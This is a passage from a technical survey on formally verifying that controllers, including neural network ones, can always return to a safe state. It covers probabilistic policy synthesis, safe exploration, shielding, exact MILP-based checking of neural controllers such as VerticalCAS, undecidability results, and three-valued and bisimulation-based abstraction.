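Their algorithm keeps lower bounds, for each state, on the probabilities of the inner formulas. While p holds and q has not yet occurred, the bound for p W q in a state may not exceed the weighted average of the bounds in the next states. They prove that if this local rule (with a matching one for the logical connectives) holds in every state the policy can reach, all the bounds are correct. The algorithm starts from the cases where some policy can keep the conditions true forever with certainty, then raises the bounds step by step until the starting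 state meets the thresholds. The resulting policy needs memory to track which bounds it is currently meeting. The method finds a policy whenever one exists that exceeds every threshold by some margin.

One of their examples shows why minimizing the overall risk isn't enough. The policy most likely to avoid a forbidden label does so with probability 3/4, but only half of its runs stay in states from which the chance of avoiding the label is at least 7/12. Under another policy, two thirds of runs do. They saw the same effect in an experiment with a robot on a slippery 7 × 7 grid with a wall down the middle. The best policy for the nested formula took the right-hand corridor, where the average risk of sliding off an edge was higher, but the robot ended up less often on squares where a slide was likely.

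The experiments covered this grid and a 9 × 10 one, and the method works on tables of states, not on networks. A more basic limit here is that Continuing PCTL excludes F. Its closest formula to recoverability is Pπ≥p(G Pπ≥q(¬stranded W docked)), which the rover that parks at (4,2) satisfies. The larger class of safety formulas that contains this fragment also excludes F, and Ohlmann and colleagues note that nobody knows whether any algorithm can always find a policy for formulas in that class or show that none exists.

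### Learning without losing the way home

A learner exploring an unknown environment has to decide, before it knows the map, whether it can come back. Older exploration algorithms avoided the question by assuming that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Under this assumption every possible target is recoverable, which is false for a helicopter that has crashed and cannot fly again.

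*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) replaces the assumption that every state can be reached from every other with a constraint on exploration. The learner is recalled at a random time T, and its exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy then brings it home with probability at least δ. This probability is averaged over T, random outcomes and the learner's beliefs about the environment.

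The order of these conditions matters, because every possible map can have a way back without any single return policy being reliable. This happens if the way back leads up on one map and left on the other, and the learner can't tell which map it is on. Averaging the maps doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a ramp is either passable or not, with equal odds. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying eventually gets up with probability 1, but the true probability is one half.

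But averaging over the recall time makes the requirement weaker than AG EF safe. Suppose the chance of recall is 1 percent per step, as in some of Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments. A rover that stays within easy reach of a safe state for 390 steps and then drives to a point of no return is 0.98-safe, because the recall has probably come by then. A guarantee at every moment requires putting the threshold inside the G.

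Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they enforced a stricter but tractable condition, which uses the averaged map and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. They tested it in simulation on a 2 km by 1 km grid map of real Martian terrain, where the rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5. They measured how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps by the drop in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The drop was 7,680 at δ = 0.98 and 35,975 at δ = 0.7. Without any constraint it was only 3,214, less than at either safety level, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater.

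Later work moved from return policies to sets of permitted actions. The safety argument in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) relies on a non-zero probability of return from each permitted state, along a route that stays within the permitted set. If the set is finite and the return policy never leaves it, the theorem about finite chains implies that the return happens with probability 1.

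Current methods mostly use shields, filters that block a learner's unsafe actions. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the probability of entering forbidden states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the designer knows the transition probabilities. Its shield uses a set of possible values, which can come from sampling, and requires an LTL formula to hold with a given probability under the worst of them. The paper proves that the shield allows exactly the policies that meet this requirement. But because the formula is in LTL, a designer who wants the rover to stay able to return would again have to label states, this time those from which some policy returns it with high enough probability under the same worst-case values.

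## Exact checking of neural controllers with continuous states, and its limits

If the rover's position and charge are real numbers, it has infinitely many states, and a model checker can't list them. But it can still work with infinite sets of states described by a few inequalities, such as b ≥ x. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) used such sets to check neural controllers against CTL formulas without approximating the network. A journal article with the same title (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) added full proofs and more experiments.

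### A closed loop made of linear pieces

In these systems, a state is a list of real numbers. The controller is a network in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z), the larger of z and 0. The graph of ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so the network is piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs divide into regions and the output follows one linear formula within each region. The environment returns at most b possible next states, each a piecewise-linear function of the current state and the controller's action. Linear inequalities describe the starting states and the labels. Checking a system with curved dynamics requires first approximating the curves with straight pieces.

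The branches are the environment's possible responses while this controller acts, so E and A here mean Eπ and Aπ. AG EF safe therefore has its strong cyclic reading, in which, from every state reachable under the controller, some path under that same controller leads back to a safe state.

A small change to the model lets us check the other reading, AπG EF safe, in which anyone may steer the rover home. We add to the state a number that is 0 while the controller drives and 1 once an operator has taken over. At each step the environment either carries out the controller's action or lets the operator take over permanently and make any move. The formula AG (taken over ∨ EF safe) then requires a path to safety from every state that the controller reaches by itself. This change increases b, because each of the operator's moves adds a branch.

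### Why no checker can always answer

No algorithm can decide AF p for all such systems, even if every state has only one successor. Akintunde and colleagues prove this using a Turing machine, a simple computer with finitely many internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No program can decide, for every Turing machine and input, whether the machine halts. If a closed loop can simulate any Turing machine, then no program can decide, for every closed loop, whether it reaches a given set of states.

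The imitation needs only four numbers. One is the machine's internal state and another is the symbol under the head, which is 0, 1 or 2. The other two hold the rest of the tape as decimal digits, with the symbols nearest the head first. Suppose the tape reads 1, 2, 0, 1, 1 and the head is on the 0. The left part is then 0.21 and the right part 0.11. If the machine's rule is to write 1 and move right, one step of the loop does the following:

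1. It adds the new symbol to the left part and divides by ten, which gives (1 + 0.21)/10 = 0.121.
2. It multiplies the right part by ten, which gives 1.1.
3. It takes the whole-number part of 1.1, which is 1, as the symbol now under the head.
4. It keeps the remainder, 0.1, as the new right part.

A move to the left does the same with the two parts exchanged. All these operations are linear except for taking the whole-number part, for which the 2021 article uses a small ReLU network. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, call this network incorrect, and they are right that it doesn't compute the whole-number part of every number. No ReLU network can, because its output changes continuously, while the whole-number part jumps at 1 and at 2. But the proof still holds, because the tape contains only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so the network's input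 always lies between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23. The network gives the right answer in those ranges, and its output changes only in the gaps between them.

The closed loop reaches a state labelled "accept" exactly when the Turing machine halts. Akintunde and colleagues state the theorem for AF accept, but it also holds for EF accept, because the system has a single path and the two formulas are equivalent on it. If the loop stays in the accepting state once it gets there, the theorem also covers recoverability, because AG EF accept is then true exactly when the machine halts.

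The network can be trivial in this construction. In one version, it always outputs the same action and the environment does all the computation. In another, the network computes the whole step and the environment copies its output into the state. Changing the network's size makes no difference, and neither does limiting the state to four quantities.

The proof depends on real numbers with unlimited digits, since every symbol on the tape takes up one digit, but no sensor measures a rover's position to a hundred decimal places. A computer that stores the four numbers in 64 bits each has at most 2^256 states, about 10^77, so the question becomes decidable in principle, though there are too many states to list in practice. The theorem also only rules out a method that works for every system. There could still be a proof about one particular rover, or a method that sometimes gives no answer.

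### A fixed number of steps

The problem becomes decidable if the formula covers only a fixed number of future steps. In bounded CTL, AXᵏ p means that p holds after k steps on all paths, and EXᵏ p means that p holds after k steps on some path. EFᵏ p abbreviates EX¹ p ∨ … ∨ EXᵏ p, and AGᵏ p abbreviates AX¹ p ∧ … ∧ AXᵏ p.

A bounded version of recoverability is AXᵐ (safe ∨ EFⁿ safe), which holds if, after every possible sequence of m steps, the system is safe or can become safe within n more. Checking this for each m from 0 to M covers every step up to M. The combined check is weaker than AG EF safe because it doesn't cover anything after step M, but stronger because it requires that a return to safety be possible within n steps.

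Akintunde and colleagues translate such formulas into mixed-integer linear programs. These are lists of linear inequalities in which some of the variables must be whole numbers, and mature commercial software can determine whether any values satisfy the whole list. For a neuron with input z and output y = ReLU(z), suppose we know that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

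- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ uδ
- y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. With δ = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. If z = 2, δ = 0 would require both y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 2, so δ must be 1 and y must be 2. The inequalities describe the neuron exactly, but the solver may have to try both values of δ for every neuron, which is what makes solving slow. Good bounds help a lot because if l and u rule out a negative z, δ can be fixed at 1 in advance.

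Putting the neurons together gives a block of inequalities that links a state to its i-th possible successor. The temporal operators then combine the blocks:

- For EX p, the program contains one new state. Extra 0-or-1 variables choose which of the b branches leads to it, and p must hold there.
- For AX p, the program contains b new states, one for each branch, and a separate copy of the inequalities for p applies to each.

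A solver searches for values that satisfy a program, but the requirement must hold from every starting state. The tool therefore encodes the negated requirement, so that any solution is a violation. If there is no solution, the requirement holds. But negation exchanges E and A, so every EX in the requirement becomes an AX in the program, with a copy for each branch.

For a ban on unsafe states this exchange is welcome. The negation of AGᵏ safe is EFᵏ ¬safe, and the solver only has to find one bad path. For recoverability, the negation is EXᵐ (¬safe ∧ AGⁿ ¬safe). The solver has to find m steps into trouble, followed by a complete tree of depth n on which no branch reaches safety. (Evidence against recoverability had the same shape on the finite table.)

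We can work out the size by counting copies of the controller. Branches from the same state can share a copy, since the controller picks its action before the environment responds. The m steps leading into trouble need m copies. The tree needs one copy at its root, b at the next level, and so on down to bⁿ⁻¹, for a total of (bⁿ − 1)/(b − 1). The table shows the totals for b = 3.

| Requirement | Copies of the controller | m = n = 6 | m = n = 10 |
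|---|---|---|---|
| Safe at each of the first m + n steps | m + n | 12 | 20 |
| After any m steps, safe within n more on every path | m + n | 12 | 20 |
| After any m steps, safe within n more on some path | m + (bⁿ − 1)/(b − 1) | 370 | 29,534 |

The middle row is the bounded form of AG AF safe. It is stronger than the requirement below it but takes far less computation to check, because a single path that stays unsafe is enough to satisfy its negation. When b = 1, the difference disappears because E and A then mean the same thing.

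The complexity of checking also depends on how E and A alternate. Checking that no unsafe state is reached within k steps is coNP-complete. Finding a violation may be hard, but one short path proves it. For bounded CTL in general, Akintunde and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-hard and lies in coNExpTime, so a violation always has a proof of at most exponential size. The hardness proof encodes logical formulas such as "for every x there is a y", where the variables are true or false. The environment branches on the two possible values of each variable in turn, and the network then evaluates the formula. AX stands for "for every" and EX for "there is". Recoverability switches only once, from all paths to some path. By the same construction, this one switch is enough to make checking it as hard as deciding "for every x there is a y" formulas, which most complexity theorists believe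 is harder than any problem in coNP.

### Two aircraft

The main 2020 experiment used VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Once a second, it issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not descend" or "climb at least this fast". It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons and scores all nine advisories from the difference in altitude, the climb rate and the time left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The pilot receives the advisory with the highest score.

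The model branches because pilots may follow an advisory more or less briskly. For some advisories, it allows any acceleration from g/4 to g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Since each state can have only finitely many successors, Akintunde and colleagues used three values from this range: g/4, 7g/24 and g/3. The verdicts are exact for these three values but don't cover the values in between. Sampling is therefore riskier for A than for E. A path to safety that uses only sampled accelerations also exists in the full model, but an unsafe path may exist there even if every sampled path is safe.

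At the start, the pilot's aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above the other aircraft and descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The requirement is AXᵏ (more than 100 feet apart in altitude), for each k from 1 to 6. The experiment compared solving one large program per question with writing a separate program for each of the 3ᵏ paths and giving these to eight solvers in parallel. The table gives the times in seconds for the slowest and fastest descents.

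| k | 19.5 ft/s: one program | 19.5 ft/s: parallel | 28.5 ft/s: one program | 28.5 ft/s: parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 4 | over 2 hours | 40 | 30 | 2.6 |
| 5 | over 2 hours | 146 | 751 | 3.8 |
| 6 | over 2 hours | 797 | over 2 hours | 569 |

At 19.5 feet per second the requirement is true for every k. At 28.5, the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other's altitude for four steps and then separate again. The parallel method is quick on those four steps because it can stop at the first bad path, but to prove the requirement true it has to finish all the programs, 729 of them at k = 6. One of the violations starts from a descent of 22.5 feet per second. The system advises a climb every second, but the descent doesn't slow down fast enough, and after three seconds the aircraft are 97.7 feet apart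 in altitude. (That isn't yet a near-collision, which also requires them to be within 500 feet horizontally, and there are still 22 seconds left before that separation is lost.)

The result at k = 6 proves a kind of recovery, since every modelled path from the fast descent is outside the danger zone again by then. This is stronger than EF, which requires only one such path. But the requirement contains no E, so its negation contains only EX, and the experiment tested only the computationally easier case.

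### More steps, but still no E

The 2021 article extends the same test to ten steps and reports much shorter run times. The single program for the slow descent at k = 6, which had run for over two hours without an answer, now took 0.18 seconds. Akintunde and colleagues credit tighter bounds on the variables. The hard cases were now those that started close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The ten-step check took 29 minutes for a descent of 40 feet per second and was still unfinished after an hour for 43.5.

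All the formulas in the article are universal too. The parallel method as implemented accepts only EX in the negated formula, so it can't handle a recoverability requirement. The single-program method could, but nobody has reported how well it would perform. The 2020 programs grew by about 3,600 inequalities per step, nearly all of them for the controller, and the largest had 22,116. At that rate, the 370 copies for m = n = 6 would need about 1.3 million inequalities. The better bounds would also help, though probably less as the tree gets deeper, because uncertainty about the state accumulates from step to step.

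We can work out the article's second example by hand. A robot crosses a frozen lake of three by three tiles, with holes at tiles 3 and 7 (counting row by row) and the goal at tile 9. The ice is slippery, so the robot may move in the direction it chose or at a right angle to it. Akintunde and colleagues found that their trained network always avoided the holes but didn't guarantee that the robot would be at the goal after any given number of steps up to ten.

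They illustrate the model with a policy that chooses down at tile 1, left at 2, up at 4, right at 5, down at 6, right at 8 and down at 9. If a move into the edge of the lake leaves the robot where it is, these seven tiles are the only ones it can reach. The robot may slip back and forth among them forever, so AF goal is false. But it can get from tile 1 to the goal at tile 9 in four steps, through 2, 5 and 6, and the other tiles are closer. The goal is reachable from all of them, so AG EF goal is true, and the two passes of an ordinary model checker would show this immediately.

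By contrast, the single-program method took 58 minutes to prove that the robot avoids the holes for eight steps, and ran out of time at nine. Its bounds treat the robot's tile as a continuous quantity, so after one slip they also allow mixtures of several tiles. Exact methods for continuous states are a poor choice for the finite parts of a system.

### Controllers with memory

A controller with memory could remember whether the rover was on its way out or home, instead of inferring it from the battery. Hosseini and colleagues verify such controllers, built from recurrent networks, which carry some numbers over from one step to the next. Their method makes these numbers part of the state. It also allows several controllers, an uncertain environment and controllers that see only part of the state, but everything must again be piecewise linear or approximated by piecewise linear functions.

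The requirements are formulas of full LTL whose basic statements are linear inequalities. Hosseini and colleagues prove that formulas with a fixed number of steps are decidable and that unbounded ones are not. For the unbounded ones they offer three partial methods, any of which may end with "unknown":

- Following all paths for a fixed number of steps can prove F p, if p occurs on every path by then, or refute G p.
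- Searching for a lasso, a path that returns to an earlier state without p having occurred, can refute F p, because the system could repeat the loop forever.
- Finding an invariant can prove G p. The invariant must contain all the starting states, have no step leading out of it, and satisfy p throughout.

One way to find an invariant is to collect every state the closed loop can reach, as a model checker does when it loads a controller into a finite model. With continuous states, this process may never terminate.

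The lasso test printed in the paper is too weak. It reports a lasso if some state is reachable at two different times, even if different paths reach it. Suppose a rover starts at (2,2) or (1,1) and drives straight to the dock. The state (1,1) is then reachable both at the start and after one step, so the test would refute F docked, although both paths reach the dock. The test needs to require that a single path visit the same state twice. If the software follows the printed version, its refutations of F formulas need to be rechecked.

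In a simulation where a cart balances a pole, the invariant method took at most 12 seconds to prove that a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps the pole within each of four angles forever. For a controller with one layer of 32, it proved the tightest bound in 41 seconds but timed out after 10,000 seconds on two of the looser ones. The looser bounds follow from the tightest, since a pole that stays within π/40 also stays within π/30, but the search's running time is unpredictable.

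In the second test, a pendulum had to eventually swing upright from an uncertain start. Searches of up to 20 steps took as long as 8,626 seconds, and three of the twelve timed out. For a simulated moon lander, checking a condition on its angle after ten steps took between 396 and 553 seconds, about four times faster than the best earlier method. An older tool timed out at six steps.

The method cannot express AG EF safe because its logic is LTL. But it is well suited to the substitute G (b ≥ x), since it accepts linear inequalities such as b ≥ x as basic statements. If someone supplies a recoverable set described by linear inequalities, an invariant inside that set proves that a safe state stays reachable under the trained controller, without the solver having to build the tree of possible returns.

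In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues knew of no other tool that checked CTL formulas on branching systems with neural controllers. There seems to be no tool from 2025 or 2026 that checks formulas with E when the states are continuous. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a verifier that checks a neural controller's trajectories against a goal and a list of unsafe sets, up to a fixed number of steps. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentVerify, a tool that uses CTL, but it works on finite-state machines that call a language model.

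## Why dividing a continuous state space into cells can give wrong answers

The two passes of an ordinary model checker handle E easily, but they need a finite model. Dividing a continuous state space into cells produces one, called an abstraction. In it, cell C leads to cell D if at least one point of C has a step to a point of D. The abstraction may have too many cells to visit, and even a computer that could visit them all might conclude that a safe state is reachable when it isn't.

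### Paths that the system cannot follow

Suppose a closed loop has a single state variable x, whose next value is x′ = 1.5x − 0.75, and states with x below 1 are safe. Subtracting 1.5 from both sides gives x′ − 1.5 = 1.5(x − 1.5), so every step multiplies the distance from 1.5 by one and a half. From 1.2, the system goes to 1.05 and then to 0.825, which is safe, and keeps falling. From 1.8, it goes to 1.95, 2.175 and 2.5125, and keeps rising, so it never reaches a safe state. If it starts at exactly 1.5, it stays there. The recoverable set is therefore x < 1.5.

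We can divide the line into cells of width 1, each of which includes its lower end but not its upper end. The points from 1 to 2 move to values between 0.75 and 2.25, so the cell 1–2 leads to 0–1, to itself and to 2–3. Since 0–1 is safe, a model checker finds EF safe true in the cell 1–2. That is wrong for every point in the upper half of the cell, including 1.8. Only the points below 7/6 (about 1.167) move to the safe cell in one step.

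The real closed loop has one successor per state, so E and A mean the same thing in it. In the abstraction, three steps lead out of the cell 1–2, only because the cell doesn't record where in it the system is. The branches don't represent different actions by the controller or an operator, or different winds. E then means "for some position the system might have", so a property stated with E can hold in the abstraction but fail from the system's actual position.

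When the requirement is to avoid forbidden states, the extra paths can cause a false alarm but not a missed violation. The abstraction contains every real path, so if none of its paths enters a forbidden cell, no real path enters a forbidden state. For an example of a false alarm, suppose x ≥ 2 is forbidden and the system starts between 1 and 1.2. The check fails because cell 1–2 leads to cell 2–3, although x falls from every starting point in that range. Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026), in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, give the general rule that truth in an abstraction carries over to the system for CTL formulas that use only the quantifier A, but not for CTL formulas in general.

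AG EF safe uses both quantifiers, so the abstraction can be wrong about it in either direction. For a system that starts at 1.2, the abstraction gives a false alarm because it has a path into 2–3 and no path back. The more dangerous error occurs when the rover may make any move its battery allows and we group its states by position alone. At every position outside the dock, some level of charge allows a move towards home, so all six cells lead back to the dock and the abstraction satisfies AG EF docked. But the real rover can drive to (4,2), from which it cannot return.

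### Smaller cells

Engineers usually remove false alarms by refining the abstraction. In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a program checks the abstraction and, if it finds a bad path, tests whether the real system can follow it. If the system can't, the path is spurious, and the program splits some cells to remove the path, then checks again. But the program refines the abstraction only when it finds a bad path, so if EF safe is wrongly true in the abstraction, the program stops and returns the wrong answer.

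Splitting the cells settles part of the example. With a boundary at 1.6, the points from 1.6 to 2 move to values between 1.65 and 2.25, so no step from there leads below 1.6, and EF safe is correctly false at 1.8. Any boundary from 1.5 to 1.8 gives the same answer at 1.8. But the cell 1–1.6 still contains both points that recover and points that don't, so neither answer is right for the whole cell. Only a boundary at exactly 1.5 separates them. Halving the original cells happens to produce that boundary, but cutting them into thirds never does, no matter how often one repeats it. With a trained network, the boundary between points that recover and points that don't depends on all the weights, and a regular grid would match it only by chance.

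Piribauer and Zschuppe's results imply that the answer need not settle as the cells get smaller. For some infinite systems, there is a CTL formula and a finite abstraction such that every refinement of the abstraction can be refined further, either to make the formula true or to make it false. Getting the same answer from two successive grids is therefore weak evidence that the answer has settled.

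### May steps, must steps and three answers

The repair is to record two kinds of step. Godefroid, in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking*, defines them as follows:

- There is a may step from C to D if at least one point of C has a step into D.
- There is a must step from C to D if every point of C has a step into D.

A formula can now have three values in a cell: yes, no and unknown. A yes or a no holds for every point in the cell. The two quantifiers need different steps:

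| | Yes requires | No requires |
|---|---|---|
| Some path satisfies p (E) | a path of must steps that satisfies p | that every path of may steps violates p |
| All paths satisfy p (A) | that every path of may steps satisfies p | a path of must steps that violates p |

The answer for EF safe is yes if a chain of must steps leads to a safe cell, and no if no chain of may steps does. If neither condition holds, the answer is unknown. Proving AG EF safe requires may steps to find every cell the system could enter and must steps to find a way back to a safe cell from each.

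In the example, no cell of width 1 between 0 and 3 has a must step to any single cell:

| Cell | May steps to | EF safe | AG EF safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | −1–0, itself | yes | yes |
| 1–2 | 0–1, itself, 2–3 | unknown | unknown |
| 2–3 | itself, 3–4 | no | no |

"Unknown" is correct for the cell 1–2, since it contains both 1.2 and 1.8.

*Abstraction-Based Model Checking Using Modal Transition Systems* (2001) reports that this kind of checking takes no more computation than ordinary abstraction does for universal formulas. Godefroid describes running an ordinary model checker twice, once to look for a yes and once to look for a no. The printed procedure uses only may steps in the run that looks for a yes. This is correct for A, but for EF safe it would bring back the wrong answer in the cell 1–2. To check recoverability, that run has to use must steps wherever the formula has an E.

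With a boundary at 1.5, the answer for the cell 1.5–2 becomes no. The answer for 1–1.5 remains unknown, even though every point in it returns to safety. Its points move to values between 0.75 and 1.5, so some become safe at once and others stay in the cell, which means the cell has no must step to safety. We can split it further. The points from 1 to 7/6 all become safe in one step, and the points from 7/6 to 23/18 all move into 1–7/6, so the answer for both of these smaller cells is yes. Each new cell settles the points that need one more step. But the number of steps grows without limit as the starting point approaches 1.5. It takes 10 steps from 1.49 and 22 from 1.4999. However many cells we use, an undecided one remains next to 1.5.

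Splitting a cell can also lose an answer that the coarser division gave. Suppose we split the safe cell 0–1 at 0.9. The points from 1 to 7/6 move to values between 0.75 and 1, so some land in 0–0.9 and others in 0.9–1. The must step is lost, so the answer for these points changes from yes back to unknown, although both halves of the split cell are safe. *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL*, by Shoham and Grumberg, solves this problem with must steps that lead to a set of cells. A cell C has such a step if every point of C has a step into at least one cell of the set. The points from 1 to 7/6 have a must step to the set of both safe halves, which restores the yes. The number of possible sets is exponential in the number of cells, though Shoham and Grumberg's construction often avoids generating most of them. Must steps to sets don't help with the cell next to 1.5. That cell has a must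 step to the set containing itself and its safer neighbour, but this doesn't rule out staying in the cell forever.

Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, used three-valued answers to check the formula AG EF. Their example is a small controller for an aircraft's landing gear. If the power fails in flight while the gear is up, the controller restarts as though the gear were down. The lever still calls for the gear to be up, and after two steps the controller reaches a state from which it can never lower the gear unless somebody switches it off and on again. This never happens in normal operation, so ordinary tests would miss it. The example is based on a real bug they found in a machine-code program with their tool. They point out that tools based on counterexample-guided refinement can't check this property.

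Their method also avoids losing answers, but without using sets of cells. It simulates the controller from its starting state with some bits unknown. When the answer is unknown, it splits an input, such as the position of the lever, instead of a cell. In the landing-gear example, one split was enough to prove the bug, while splitting states took several rounds. They prove that the method always finds the answer eventually, but they apply it to finite systems. For continuous systems, *A Uniform Approach to Three-Valued Semantics for µ-Calculus on Abstractions* (2009) gives three-valued abstractions of hybrid automata, which switch between a finite number of modes, each with its own continuous motion. A yes or no answer from these abstractions is reliable for every fixed-point formula, including the one for AG EF safe, but refinement may never produce such an answer.

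### Groupings that lose nothing

Unknown answers arise where a may step is not also a must step. A bisimulation groups states so that every may step is also a must step. All states in a group have the same labels, and if one has a step into some group, so do all the others.

Grouping states preserves every formula of CTL* if all states in a group have the same labels and can step into the same groups. Suppose s and t are in the same group, and consider any path from s. The state t can step into the next group on that path, the state it reaches can step into the group after that, and so on, so t has a path through the same groups in the same order. The proof then builds up the formula from the inside, starting with the labels. If each inner part of a formula has the same truth value at every state in a group, then any combination of G, F, X and U applied to those parts has the same truth value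 on both matching paths. So "some path satisfies this" is true at both s and t or at neither, and the same goes for "all paths". A model checker can therefore work on the groups, and its answer holds for the states.

The example has no finite bisimulation. By repeating EX, we can write a formula that is true only when safety is exactly 10 steps away, which is the case at 1.49 but not at 1.4999. States that are different numbers of steps from safety must therefore be in different groups, and there are infinitely many such numbers.

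AG EF safe contains no X, however, so it doesn't need the step counts. *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking* makes the general point that giving up X allows smaller abstractions. A stutter-insensitive bisimulation requires matching paths to visit the same groups in the same order, but they may spend different numbers of steps in each. For the example, three groups are enough:

- x < 1, where the system stays forever.
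- 1 ≤ x < 1.5, from which it always ends up in the first group.
- x ≥ 1.5, where it also stays forever.

AG EF safe is true in the two lower groups and false in the top one, which is correct. But getting this result requires knowing that the boundary is at 1.5 and proving that no path stays in the middle group forever.

Some kinds of continuous system always have a finite bisimulation. The best known are timed automata, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the early 1990s. These are finite-state machines with clocks that all run at the same speed, and the machine can only reset the clocks to zero and compare them with whole numbers. Once a clock passes the largest number in any comparison, its exact value no longer matters. Below that, all that matters is the whole-number part of each clock, whether its fractional part is zero, and the order of the fractional parts, so there are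 finitely many cases. Around 2000, Gerardo Lafferriere, George Pappas and Shankar Sastry found another such class, the o-minimal hybrid systems. Within a mode, their state can change in much more complex ways than a clock does, but every change of mode must set the state to a value that doesn't depend on the old one.

Closed loops with a neural controller rarely fit either description. The network multiplies the state's values by its weights, which clocks don't allow, and each new state depends on the previous one, so no step makes the state independent of its past. In the example, a single multiplication ruled out a finite bisimulation even without a network. No general method can find a finite bisimulation for every piecewise-linear closed loop, because such a method would decide the reachability questions that the previous section showed to be undecidable.

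Approximate bisimulation, which Antoine Girard and Pappas proposed in 2007, only requires matching paths to stay within some distance ε of each other, so a formula carries over once one widens or narrows its labels by ε. Giordano Pola, Girard and Paulo Tabuada later showed that a finite approximation exists for any ε if the states are bounded and any two paths under the same inputs converge over time. The example fails this condition because 1.49 and 1.51 start close together and move apart forever. The condition is also a poor fit for recoverability in general, because when all paths converge, inputs that take one state well inside the safe set eventually take every other state there too, leaving hardly any points of no return to find.

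### Learning the groups

*Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) searches for a stutter-insensitive bisimulation automatically. A learner proposes a grouping that works for a small sample of pairs of states. A verifier then searches the entire state space for two states in the same group that violate the conditions. If it finds such a pair, it adds it to the sample and the learner proposes a new grouping. If no such pair exists, the grouping is correct for the whole system, even an infinite one, and an ordinary model checker can check the grouped system. Both the learner and the verifier use Z3, a program that solves systems of logical and arithmetic constraints.

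A decision tree defines the groups. Its top nodes test the labels, and the nodes below test linear inequalities whose coefficients the learner chooses. If no coefficients fit the sample, the program adds another layer to the tree. The learner also chooses a ranking function, which assigns a natural number to each pair of states and proves that no path can put off a matching step forever. Suppose s and t are in the same group and s has a step to s′. Then at least one of the following must hold:

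- t has a step into the group of s′.
- s′ is still in the same group, and the rank goes down.
- t has a step that stays in the group and lowers the rank.

A natural number can decrease only finitely many times, so t eventually has to match the move. The method also requires every state to have at most k successors, for some fixed k. "t has a step" then becomes a list of at most k possibilities, which Z3 handles far more easily than an open-ended "there exists".

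In one example, a program with two integers x and y runs while x is positive. In each round it subtracts one number from the other, depending on their values and on a free choice. The learner divided the running states by whether 2x − y ≤ 0. One of the two groups contained exactly the states from which the program can either stop or run forever, a distinction that no LTL formula could make.

Abate and colleagues compared their program with T2, the only other tool they knew of for branching-time formulas on infinite systems with free choices. Four of the formulas are recovery requirements, two of them with a condition attached. The times are in seconds:

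| Formula | Learned bisimulation | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| AG EF (w ≥ 1) | 0.33 | 3.64 |
| AG EF (w = 1) | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| AG (a = 1 ⇒ EF r = 1) | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| AG (s = 1 ⇒ EF u = 1) | 0.28 | 0.47 |

The differences are mostly small, but one learned grouping can be reused for every formula that has the same labels and no X, while T2 has to start again for each formula. T2 also timed out after 500 seconds on the linear-time formula GF (w ≥ 1) for the program in the first row.

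The comparison with decision diagrams is more striking. For finite versions of the program in the third row, the model checker nuXmv took 4 seconds with 2¹³ states and 65 seconds with 2¹⁵, and it timed out with 2¹⁷. Learning the groups for the infinite version took 0.3 seconds in that test. (The published tables aren't entirely consistent. Two other programs appear with times of just over a second in one table and as timeouts in another.)

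All these systems have whole numbers as states, which makes the learner's task much easier than it would be for a neural controller on real-valued states. The inequalities x < 1.5 and x < 1.7 divide the whole numbers in the same way, so the learner can choose any coefficient within a range. With real-valued states, only one boundary is correct, and for a neural controller that boundary may have a great many pieces, whereas the decision trees in these tests needed only a few inequalities.

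The ranking function also causes trouble, because a real number can decrease forever by smaller and smaller amounts. A real-valued rank is therefore a valid proof only if it drops by at least a fixed amount each time. Abate and colleagues use affine ranks, which are weighted sums of the state variables plus a constant. No affine rank works for the middle group of the example. Such a rank has a limited range between 1 and 1.5, so it can drop by that amount only a limited number of times, but points near 1.5 need arbitrarily many steps. The logarithm of the distance from 1.5 changes by the same amount at every step, but using it gives the solver nonlinear problems, which are much slower to solve and sometimes undecidable.

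The verifier would also have to analyze the network in the successors of both s and t, and each ReLU neuron in each copy of the network adds a choice between two cases. The method would not work at all if the wind could have any strength up to some limit, because a state would then have infinitely many successors.

### Predicate abstraction of trained policies

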